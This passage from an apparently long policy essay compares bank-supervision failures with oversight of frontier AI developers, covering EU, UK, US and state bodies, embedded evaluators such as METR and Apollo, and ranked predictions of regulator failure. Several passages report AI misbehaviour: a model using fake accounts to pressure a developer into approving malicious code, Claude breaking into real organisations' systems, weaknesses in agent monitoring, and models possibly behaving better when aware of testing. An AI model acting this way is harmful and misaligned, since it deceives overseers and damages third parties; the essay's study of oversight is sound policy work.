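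Bowman defends these changes by arguing that supervisors had been focusing on the wrong things. In June 2026 testimony published by the Federal Reserve, she said that staff had reviewed every outstanding matter requiring attention. Many concerned procedures or documentation rather than a threat to the bank's safety. Others held small banks to practices designed for the largest and most complex ones. In her view, these demands "diverted bank and examiner attention away from material financial risks". But in *Opening remarks* (2026), delivered to an Atlanta Fed conference in February, she said that the new emphasis "does not mean neglecting nonfinancial risk" and that examiners would still issue findings about weak risk management where appropriate.

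The SVB case supports much of Bowman's argument. Tarullo, who opposes the new policy, agrees that SVB's supervisors looked almost exclusively at how the bank managed its liquidity risk rather than at its actual liquidity, which was getting worse. Correia and colleagues found that financial statements gave better early warning of failure than examiners' ratings did, which also gives Bowman's argument some support.

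Poor processes are often the first sign of a financial problem. SVB had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed. When its models showed too much risk, it changed the models' assumptions rather than its business. Tarullo says that a "redder flag for supervisors is hard to imagine". Both process failures came before the losses showed up in SVB's capital ratio, so a supervisor who looked only at that ratio would have seen a healthy bank.

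The two sides agree more about SVB than their arguments suggest. The bank's examiners found weak processes and asked for better ones, when they should have investigated the risks those weaknesses hid and told the bank to reduce them. Dropping trivial findings would free up time for this work. But discouraging findings about process until the financial danger is clear would remove some of the earliest evidence without correcting the examiners' failure to follow up on it.

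### Independence from politicians

If politicians push for leniency in good times, one remedy is to give them less influence over supervisors. Congress has partly done this by giving the banking agencies broad powers to write rules, a duty to supervise beyond those rules, and their own sources of income, so that legislators cannot use the annual budget to control them. Tarullo suggests that this works as a commitment device, a way for Congress to limit its own influence after a crisis, before the pressure for leniency returns.

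The agencies already had these protections in 2006, but members of Congress could still summon their leaders to a hearing and attack the property guidance. Independent funding also does little to protect agencies from a president who appoints leaders who favor lighter supervision. Tarullo does not think the protection should be absolute, because elected governments are entitled to choose more lending and accept more risk. He objects to making that choice through supervision, where few people can see it.

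Independence is also politically weaker in bank supervision than in monetary policy, where decades of law and custom support it. Tarullo expects it to weaken further if the Supreme Court's broad view of presidential power over agencies undermines the independence Congress gave them. Agency leaders would then answer much more directly to the president. A president who wanted faster lending before an election could ask an agency's head to demand more proof from examiners, and no published rule would have to change.

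## What AI oversight bodies can see and do

No government agency has the same powers over frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) as the OCC has over national banks. The European Union comes closest. Two American states require developers to publish and report certain information, while Britain and the US federal government rely mostly on cooperation. Since October 2026, some developers have also let outside researchers work in their offices.

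### The government bodies

The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Act sets the strictest duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such risk. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep technical documentation for the office.

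The AI Office can demand documents and, if those are not enough, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can ask for access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. If the developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

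However, these powers are designed for products on the market. The Act largely excludes research and testing before release, so the office may have little power over a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, has no legal power over developers. It tests their models with their agreement, sometimes before release. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also depends on voluntary agreements and is much smaller. In 2024 Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million. If either body finds that a model is dangerous, the developer can still release it.

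California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document stating which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally, so California may learn of dangers in unreleased models that go unreported under the EU's rules.

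But the Office of Emergency Services cannot test those models. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar disclosure duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It creates an AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, the bank supervisor that closed Signature Bank in 2023. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor had that ban removed in negotiations.

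| Body | What must developers provide? | Can it inspect or test? | Can it delay or stop a model? | Who pays? | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documentation, risk assessments, incident reports | Yes | Yes, on the EU market | EU budget | More than 125 in 2025, including lawyers and economists |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing by law | With consent | No | UK government | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 |
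| US CAISI | Nothing by law | With consent | No | US government | Far fewer than the UK institute |
| California: emergency office and attorney general | Safety framework, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | No testing power | No | State government | The law creates no technical team |
| New York: AI office (from 2027) | Much the same as California | No testing power | No | Charges on large developers | Still being set up |

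A bank supervisor is supposed to have both expertise and power. The UK institute probably has the most expertise but has no power, while the AI Office has power but a smaller technical team than its headcount suggests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Third-party evaluators do much of the outside testing of AI models. These organisations test a developer's models or review its safety claims, usually without legal powers. Governments rely on them too. The nonprofit METR, one of the best known, works with the UK institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. The developers it evaluates also give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

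Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This included the models' raw chains of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem. The assessment period lasted one month.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent, and said Anthropic would grant this access whether or not other developers did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made the same promise. The News International's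 *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that outside experts, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, replied with a list of conditions.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

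Anthropic was the first AI company to let outside evaluators work inside it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, that METR will publish its results, and that Anthropic is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

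METR published its first major findings from this period on 5 November, in a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that confidential information would not help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR acknowledges that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

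### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI first published principles for outside assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. In November it signed up four organisations, each with a limited task:

- Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
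- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

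OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* promises embedded assessors some of the resources the company's own researchers use. Depending on the task, these include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This is far more than developers normally show outsiders.

Conversations with employees are more restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI has pre-approved certain employees to speak to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that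 it expects the relationships to deepen.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If it can't find the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents rumours from being published as findings, but gives OpenAI some control over the evidence it is least likely to volunteer.

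Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the deal. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also makes public the conditions its staff will work under.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. That seems right for now, because an arrangement of six weeks or four months, with a fixed subject and a list of approved contacts, is closer to a thorough inspection than to permanent supervision.

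### How this differs from bank supervision

The law requires a large bank to admit examiners, and the bank cannot narrow the examination, choose the agency's staff or end the visit. An evaluator at Anthropic might read similar documents, but has access only because the company agreed, and it may not agree again.

Rosenbacke and colleagues list three things that Anthropic's plan leaves out: pay that the company does not control, a known series of escalating measures, and the power to act. On the first, they slightly overstate bank supervisors' independence, since banks' fees fund the OCC and many state agencies, though a bank cannot refuse to pay. The other two differences are clearer. An evaluator that thinks a training run is dangerous can tell the company and, as far as its contract allows, the public, but it cannot order the company to stop.

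Evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, who must keep most of their warnings secret. METR can publish its conclusions while customers, investors and legislators still have time to respond. Publication is the only pressure an evaluator can apply, so a redaction weakens an evaluator more than it would weaken a regulator who could act on the same evidence in private.

The voluntary arrangement could be a first stage. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread, published its findings, and could suspend or expel them. They propose that developers sign contracts giving an independent supervisor the right to halt certain steps, such as starting a very large training run or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. The clearing house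 could threaten its members with the loss of something they needed, but an AI evaluator has nothing comparable to withhold. Such a contract would therefore work only if a developer agreed in advance to be stopped and a court would enforce the agreement.

### Wills's case for supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Peter Wills argues that governments should supervise these developers themselves. He says supervision suits an industry that is changing too fast for detailed rules, because supervisors have access to non-public information and discretion over how to respond.

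His scheme would start with a law that bans certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts supervision. Officials would receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could also ask for more information, read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings. At first they might do little beyond spreading good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

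Wills thinks this would let governments prepare for dangers that are still speculative without imposing heavy rules too early. Supervisors would also learn about new capabilities before the public did and could see how developers were using their models internally. This would fill the largest gap in the EU's powers. It should also be affordable, because only a handful of companies work at the frontier.

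Wills does not recommend supervision for every industry. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, sets three conditions:

1. No other kind of regulation can achieve the goal.
2. The goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion.
3. Supervision could actually achieve the goal.

Wills believes frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is plausible as long as nobody can write a reliable rule for what makes a model safe, though strict liability for harm or a simple cap on computing power might achieve part of the goal. The second depends on how dangerous one expects AI to become. The banking record is most relevant to the third, because SVB's supervisors had the information and discretion that Wills recommends but chose to wait.

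Wills concedes several risks. Supervisors may defer to the industry, particularly when companies can pay far more than the government. Their remit may grow until they lose sight of the most serious dangers. They may use their discretion arbitrarily or hold back useful products, and companies may struggle to know what the law requires. Hackers may try to steal what companies have told the agency. In response, he proposes careful design, a narrow remit, strong security, and recruiting people who will accept lower pay for public service and real authority. The UK institute has shown that a government can hire technical staff, but their willingness to block a release has not been tested.

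### The bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law that creates such a supervisor. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which could serve as a foundation for one. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and ban developers from releasing an advanced model without taking part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data or the model itself on request, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. If a developer cooperated, the ban would not by itself let officials block its model for doing badly in the tests.

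On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress.

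The requirement that a danger be "imminent" could matter more than the need to go to court. If officials concluded that a model had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next year, most people would find that intolerable, but a judge might reasonably decide that the danger was not imminent. At SVB, the best time to act on interest rate risk came more than a year before the failure, when nobody could have called the danger imminent. The EU's test is easier to meet, because the AI Office can demand measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern".

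The case for a strict test is that blocking a widely used model would be expensive, and a court hearing would protect a company from the arbitrary decisions Wills worries about. But a court could also provide that protection under a lower standard, by checking whether officials had good evidence of a serious risk, however distant.

Anthropic responded to the criticism about state laws by calling the wording "not precise enough" and saying it would rewrite it. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. Under such legislation, embedded evaluators would be a legal requirement rather than something the company allows voluntarily.

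Amodei also wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, let states go further in most areas, and not weaken companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points but would let federal law override the states only on the specific matters it covers. "Most areas" leaves room for dispute, and whether the laws in California and New York survive could depend on the exceptions.

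## Which of these failures AI regulators should expect

Five features of bank supervision helped to produce knowing inaction. The argument from banks to AI is that the oversight of AI developers shares these features, so its officials will probably also learn of dangers and fail to act in time:

1. Oversight depends on confidential information and on officials' discretion.
2. Stopping a model has visible costs now, while the harm avoided is uncertain.
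3. Overseers rely on developers' own tests and staff.
4. Developers can play jurisdictions against each other.
5. Overseers and developers recruit from one small pool of people.

The argument fails if the premises are false, or if AI differs from banking in some other way that matters more. Even if it holds, it only gives reason to expect AI regulators to act late or weakly, rather than not at all, because supervisors took public action against most failing banks before they failed.

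### Confidential information and discretion

Overseers clearly depend on confidential information, as California does for the risks of unreleased models and METR does for its work at Anthropic.

The claim about discretion is much weaker, because most of these bodies have little power that they could choose not to use. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes that the US export control agency and CAISI jointly handle reports of AI dangers, but notes that neither can currently require such reports or enforce a response. If a body has no power to stop a dangerous release, its failure to stop one isn't knowing inaction.

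The EU's AI Office is the main body that could be guilty today of knowing inaction in the strict sense, and it has had enforcement powers only since August. The premise is partly a forecast about the supervisors that Wills and others want governments to create. Mehta's more general point already applies. Researchers have built many tools for finding dangerous capabilities but have done much less to ensure that findings reach someone who can respond.

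### The cost of stopping a model

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can still change how it develops but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, people depend on it and changing it is expensive.

AI developers are spending heavily before anyone knows how dangerous their systems will be. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many lasting years. A developer that had to pause would keep paying for chips it could not fully use. It could tell officials how much each month of the pause cost, while they could reply only with a probability of harm that other experts would dispute.

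However, strict bank supervision has almost no supporters in good times, while caution about AI has some inside the industry. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. An AI regulator would therefore hear from both sides. But an official has to decide about a particular model on a particular date, and can't tell from a 10% risk over a decade whether the next release is the dangerous one. The premise mostly holds, because the developer's evidence about cost will still be more specific than anyone's evidence about harm.

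### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports in which it argues that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, and METR has reviewed parts of them. These reviews are the best evidence so far on whether an overseer can disagree with a developer it relies on for information.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It found the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

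Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) made a longer case and included a review by Claude, the model family under assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined its section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* was written for METR and published on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

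Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. These examples made the reviewers think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers saw only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating went deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks, and they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data.

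METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase in pace. If the pace doubled and that guess is right, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help.

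Anthropic's own August estimate differed between the public and private versions of its report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

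The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's safety framework has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

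### What the public could not see

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted evidence from the November assessment, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

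According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable defence, because publishing ways to speed up AI research is unlikely to make AI safer. But a government supervisor could read the evidence without revealing it to competitors. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena it.

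METR's work supports the idea that overseers rely on developers. The figures for unreleased models came from Anthropic, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself. Overseers can also depend on developers to know whether a problem has been fixed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. The OTS similarly relied on WaMu's own database to track whether the bank had corrected its problems.

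But this reliance has not stopped METR from publicly criticising Anthropic's evidence three times in 2026. Governments can also run their own tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explained the improvement. An overseer without its own results would have had little basis to disagree.

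Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose a developer's mistakes. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases of Claude breaking into real organisations' systems and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that, while assembling records for METR, the company came across transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

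All of this worked because Anthropic was cooperating. METR acknowledged in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. It also noted in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what a developer's employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

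The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. The public accounts do not establish what METR heard or whether OpenAI had already agreed to share it. This may have been ordinary discipline if the information had nothing to do with METR's work, but if METR needed it to judge a risk, OpenAI punished the kind of disclosure that makes outside evaluation useful.

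The effect of the dismissals on other employees may not depend on who is right. Tarullo describes bank examiners who avoid a subject because they are unsure what their superiors will accept, and a developer's staff could react the same way. Under OpenAI's later arrangement with Apollo, some employees at least know that they may talk, but OpenAI chose those employees.

### Rivalry between jurisdictions

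A bank can leave a strict supervisor by changing its charter, but an AI developer cannot avoid the EU's AI Act without giving up its European customers. The Act applies to any model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the planned Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

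Developers can still try to replace a strict overseer with a weaker one. In the United States, the main dispute is whether federal law should override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October 2026 would also have overridden some of these laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because of how much state law it would override.

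Developers have a fair argument for a single national law. Fifty different sets of duties would be costly, and a federal supervisor would end any competition between states to be the most lenient. Congress could in theory create a strong supervisor and override the states at the same time. But if the federal body were weak, no state regulator would be left to notice, as the FDIC belatedly did with WaMu.

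The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had also delayed some of its rules. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Many of these duties had been due to apply in August 2026. European governments worried about falling behind the United States and China, but the technical standards that companies needed were also late, which was a good reason for some delay. The postponement suggests that AI deadlines can slip under pressure. It is only weak evidence that the EU will be lenient with frontier developers, because the amendment did not postpone the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

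Countries probably compete harder over AI than bank supervisors compete for fees. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei says a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. An official who delays a model can expect critics to say the delay helps a rival country, even if no developer threatens to move.

### One small pool of people

Several people have worked at both AI companies and government AI institutes. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, who directed that institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind.

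Evaluators recruit from the same pool as the AI companies they assess. METR disclosed that one member of the team assessing Anthropic had discussed a role there and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, accepts free use of developers' models, and acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Gyges adds that METR received $10 million from a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that this money was meant for METR from the start. These ties would disqualify a financial auditor, and METR's independence deserves more scrutiny than it gets. But Gyges wrote in September, before METR published two assessments that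 must have been unwelcome to Anthropic.

The evidence from banking is also a reason for caution about restricting hiring from industry. Lucca and colleagues found that movement between regulators and banks was more consistent with demand for expertise than with an exchange of favours. An institute that refused to hire people from developers would know less about how models work and have to trust the developers more.

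The labour market is much smaller in AI than in banking. An American bank examiner who annoys one bank could still look for work at more than 4,000 others, while someone who specialises in the most capable models may have only half a dozen possible employers outside government and nonprofits. The specialist therefore has a stronger incentive to stay on good terms with each company, even if none offers a job in exchange for leniency.

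Research on capture in AI policy also points to other channels. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy. Fifteen said that companies influence policy by shaping which issues get attention. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. Seven pointed to the industry's high status, a form of what Kwak calls cultural capture. The interviews record experts' beliefs and don't measure how often these methods work. They are also more about how rules are made than how particular companies are supervised. Still, they suggest a ban on job moves between regulators and AI companies would leave most of the industry's influence in place.

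### How AI differs from banking

AI regulators have no equivalent of the capital ratio that bank supervisors can point to, so every decision to intervene depends on a judgement that the developer can dispute. This makes inaction more likely. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on existing tests may mean only that the model learned to pass them during training.

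Mehta proposes three substitutes. The first estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. The second measure counts hours of expert testing, giving less weight to testers who have less independence or access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by independent testers who can only send a model questions count as 200, while 300 hours with full access count as 300. The third measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. A low score on it, or a high compute-at-risk, would bring stricter controls.

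These measures could be useful, but developers would supply much of the data, as banks do for their internal models. Multiplying by reach also creates a loophole, because a very capable model in complete isolation has a reach of zero and so appears to pose no risk. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for models above a certain level of capability.

The lack of past AI disasters also makes inaction more likely. Correia and colleagues could check bank ratings against about 550 failures, but an AI official who wants to stop a model has no similar record to show how often such warnings came before a catastrophe. However, developers keep far more complete records of what their models do than anything a bank examiner has, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts illustrates. If overseers can study near misses in those records, they may be able to learn from them without waiting for a disaster.

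Because there are only a few frontier developers, regulators can watch each one closely and should notice problems sooner. Acting on those problems is harder, because halting one model may interrupt services used by millions of people and perhaps by the government's own agencies. Governments have a similar difficulty with their largest banks. On balance, having so few developers probably makes inaction more likely, since in most of the bank failures above, supervisors knew about the problems but were reluctant to act.

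Faster change makes an overseer more likely to act too late, even if nobody is reluctant to intervene. SVB's supervisors took more than nine months after their first liquidity findings to downgrade the bank. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in nine months as it used to make in 18. A finding about one model may be out of date before an agency agrees on a response.

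The possibility of irreversible harm gives regulators a stronger reason to act early. If missing a danger does 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, delay is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. But an official would struggle to prove a 1% chance to a court or a minister, especially for a kind of harm that has never happened. Unless the law accepts a low probability as grounds for action, the higher stakes will mostly add to the cases where officials should act but cannot justify doing so.

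The best reason for optimism is that developers have asked for restraint. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk agreed in September that the industry should slow down, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic also said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety. The heads of WaMu and Countrywide probably would not have done the same in 2005. Officials who intervene can quote the companies' own warnings, which makes inaction less likely.

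An AI company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still fight an order that stops only its own model, because its competitors would gain. Companies' calls for restraint should therefore help a regulator most when the regulator applies the same limit to all developers at once.

### Expected failures, from most to least likely

The ranking below covers overseers that have a usable power, including evaluators, whose power is to publish. It leaves out government bodies without legal powers, such as CAISI and the UK institute. The order is a judgement, since none of the ranked overseers has operated long enough to have a record.

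1. **Acting too late.** An overseer identifies a problem and discusses it with the developer while newer models arrive. The sign to watch is the time between the AI Office's first written concern and its first binding measure. If the developer releases two more generations of models in between, the prediction was right. A binding measure while the original model is still the developer's newest would count against it.

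2. **Asking for better procedures instead of less risk.** With no agreed measure of danger, it is easier to demand another test or plan than a change to the model. SVB's supervisors did much the same. If nearly all of the AI Office's demands in its first few years concern documents and processes, this failure has occurred. Orders that restrict what a model can do, or who can use it, would be evidence against it.

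3. **Raising the burden of proof under political pressure.** Confirmation would be a delay to the EU's duties for general-purpose models, or a federal law that overrides state rules and requires proof of imminent harm. A regulator that restrained a popular model on the basis of a serious but distant risk, and kept its powers afterwards, would refute it.

4. **Accepting the developer's account of how serious a problem is.** METR's 2026 reviews are already some evidence against this, which is why it is not higher. It would move up if overseers repeatedly agreed with developers' risk ratings and the developers later had to revise them upward. It would move down if overseers regularly published different ratings first, based on tests of their own.

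5. **Softening criticism to keep access.** An evaluator that loses access after a harsh report, followed by milder reports from the others, would be strong confirmation. Developers could help to refute it by renewing the access of their toughest critics on the same or better terms.

6. **Leniency in the hope of a job.** The banking evidence for this is the weakest, though AI's small labour market could make it more common. Researchers could test it by comparing officials who reviewed the same developer. If those whom the developer later hired had been consistently milder than their colleagues, the suspicion would be justified. If they had been equally strict or stricter, developers are probably hiring them for their expertise.

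## Rules that force a regulator to act

Officials who oversee AI are most likely to fail by acting too late. One remedy is for a legislature to decide in calm times what officials must do after a given finding, before anyone knows which firm the rule will affect. This is a commitment device, like the independent funding that Congress gave the banking agencies, but it binds the officials themselves. An examiner doesn't have to guess what a superior will support, and the agency can tell an angry legislator that the law required it to act. But a fixed rule will sometimes require action against a firm that officials would have been right to spare.

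The best-tested example of such rules comes from the United States. In April 1991 GAO reported on 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. Regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work with banks informally, and in about half the cases neither the bank's capital nor the underlying problem improved. GAO judged that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72. It proposed a "tripwire system" that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices.

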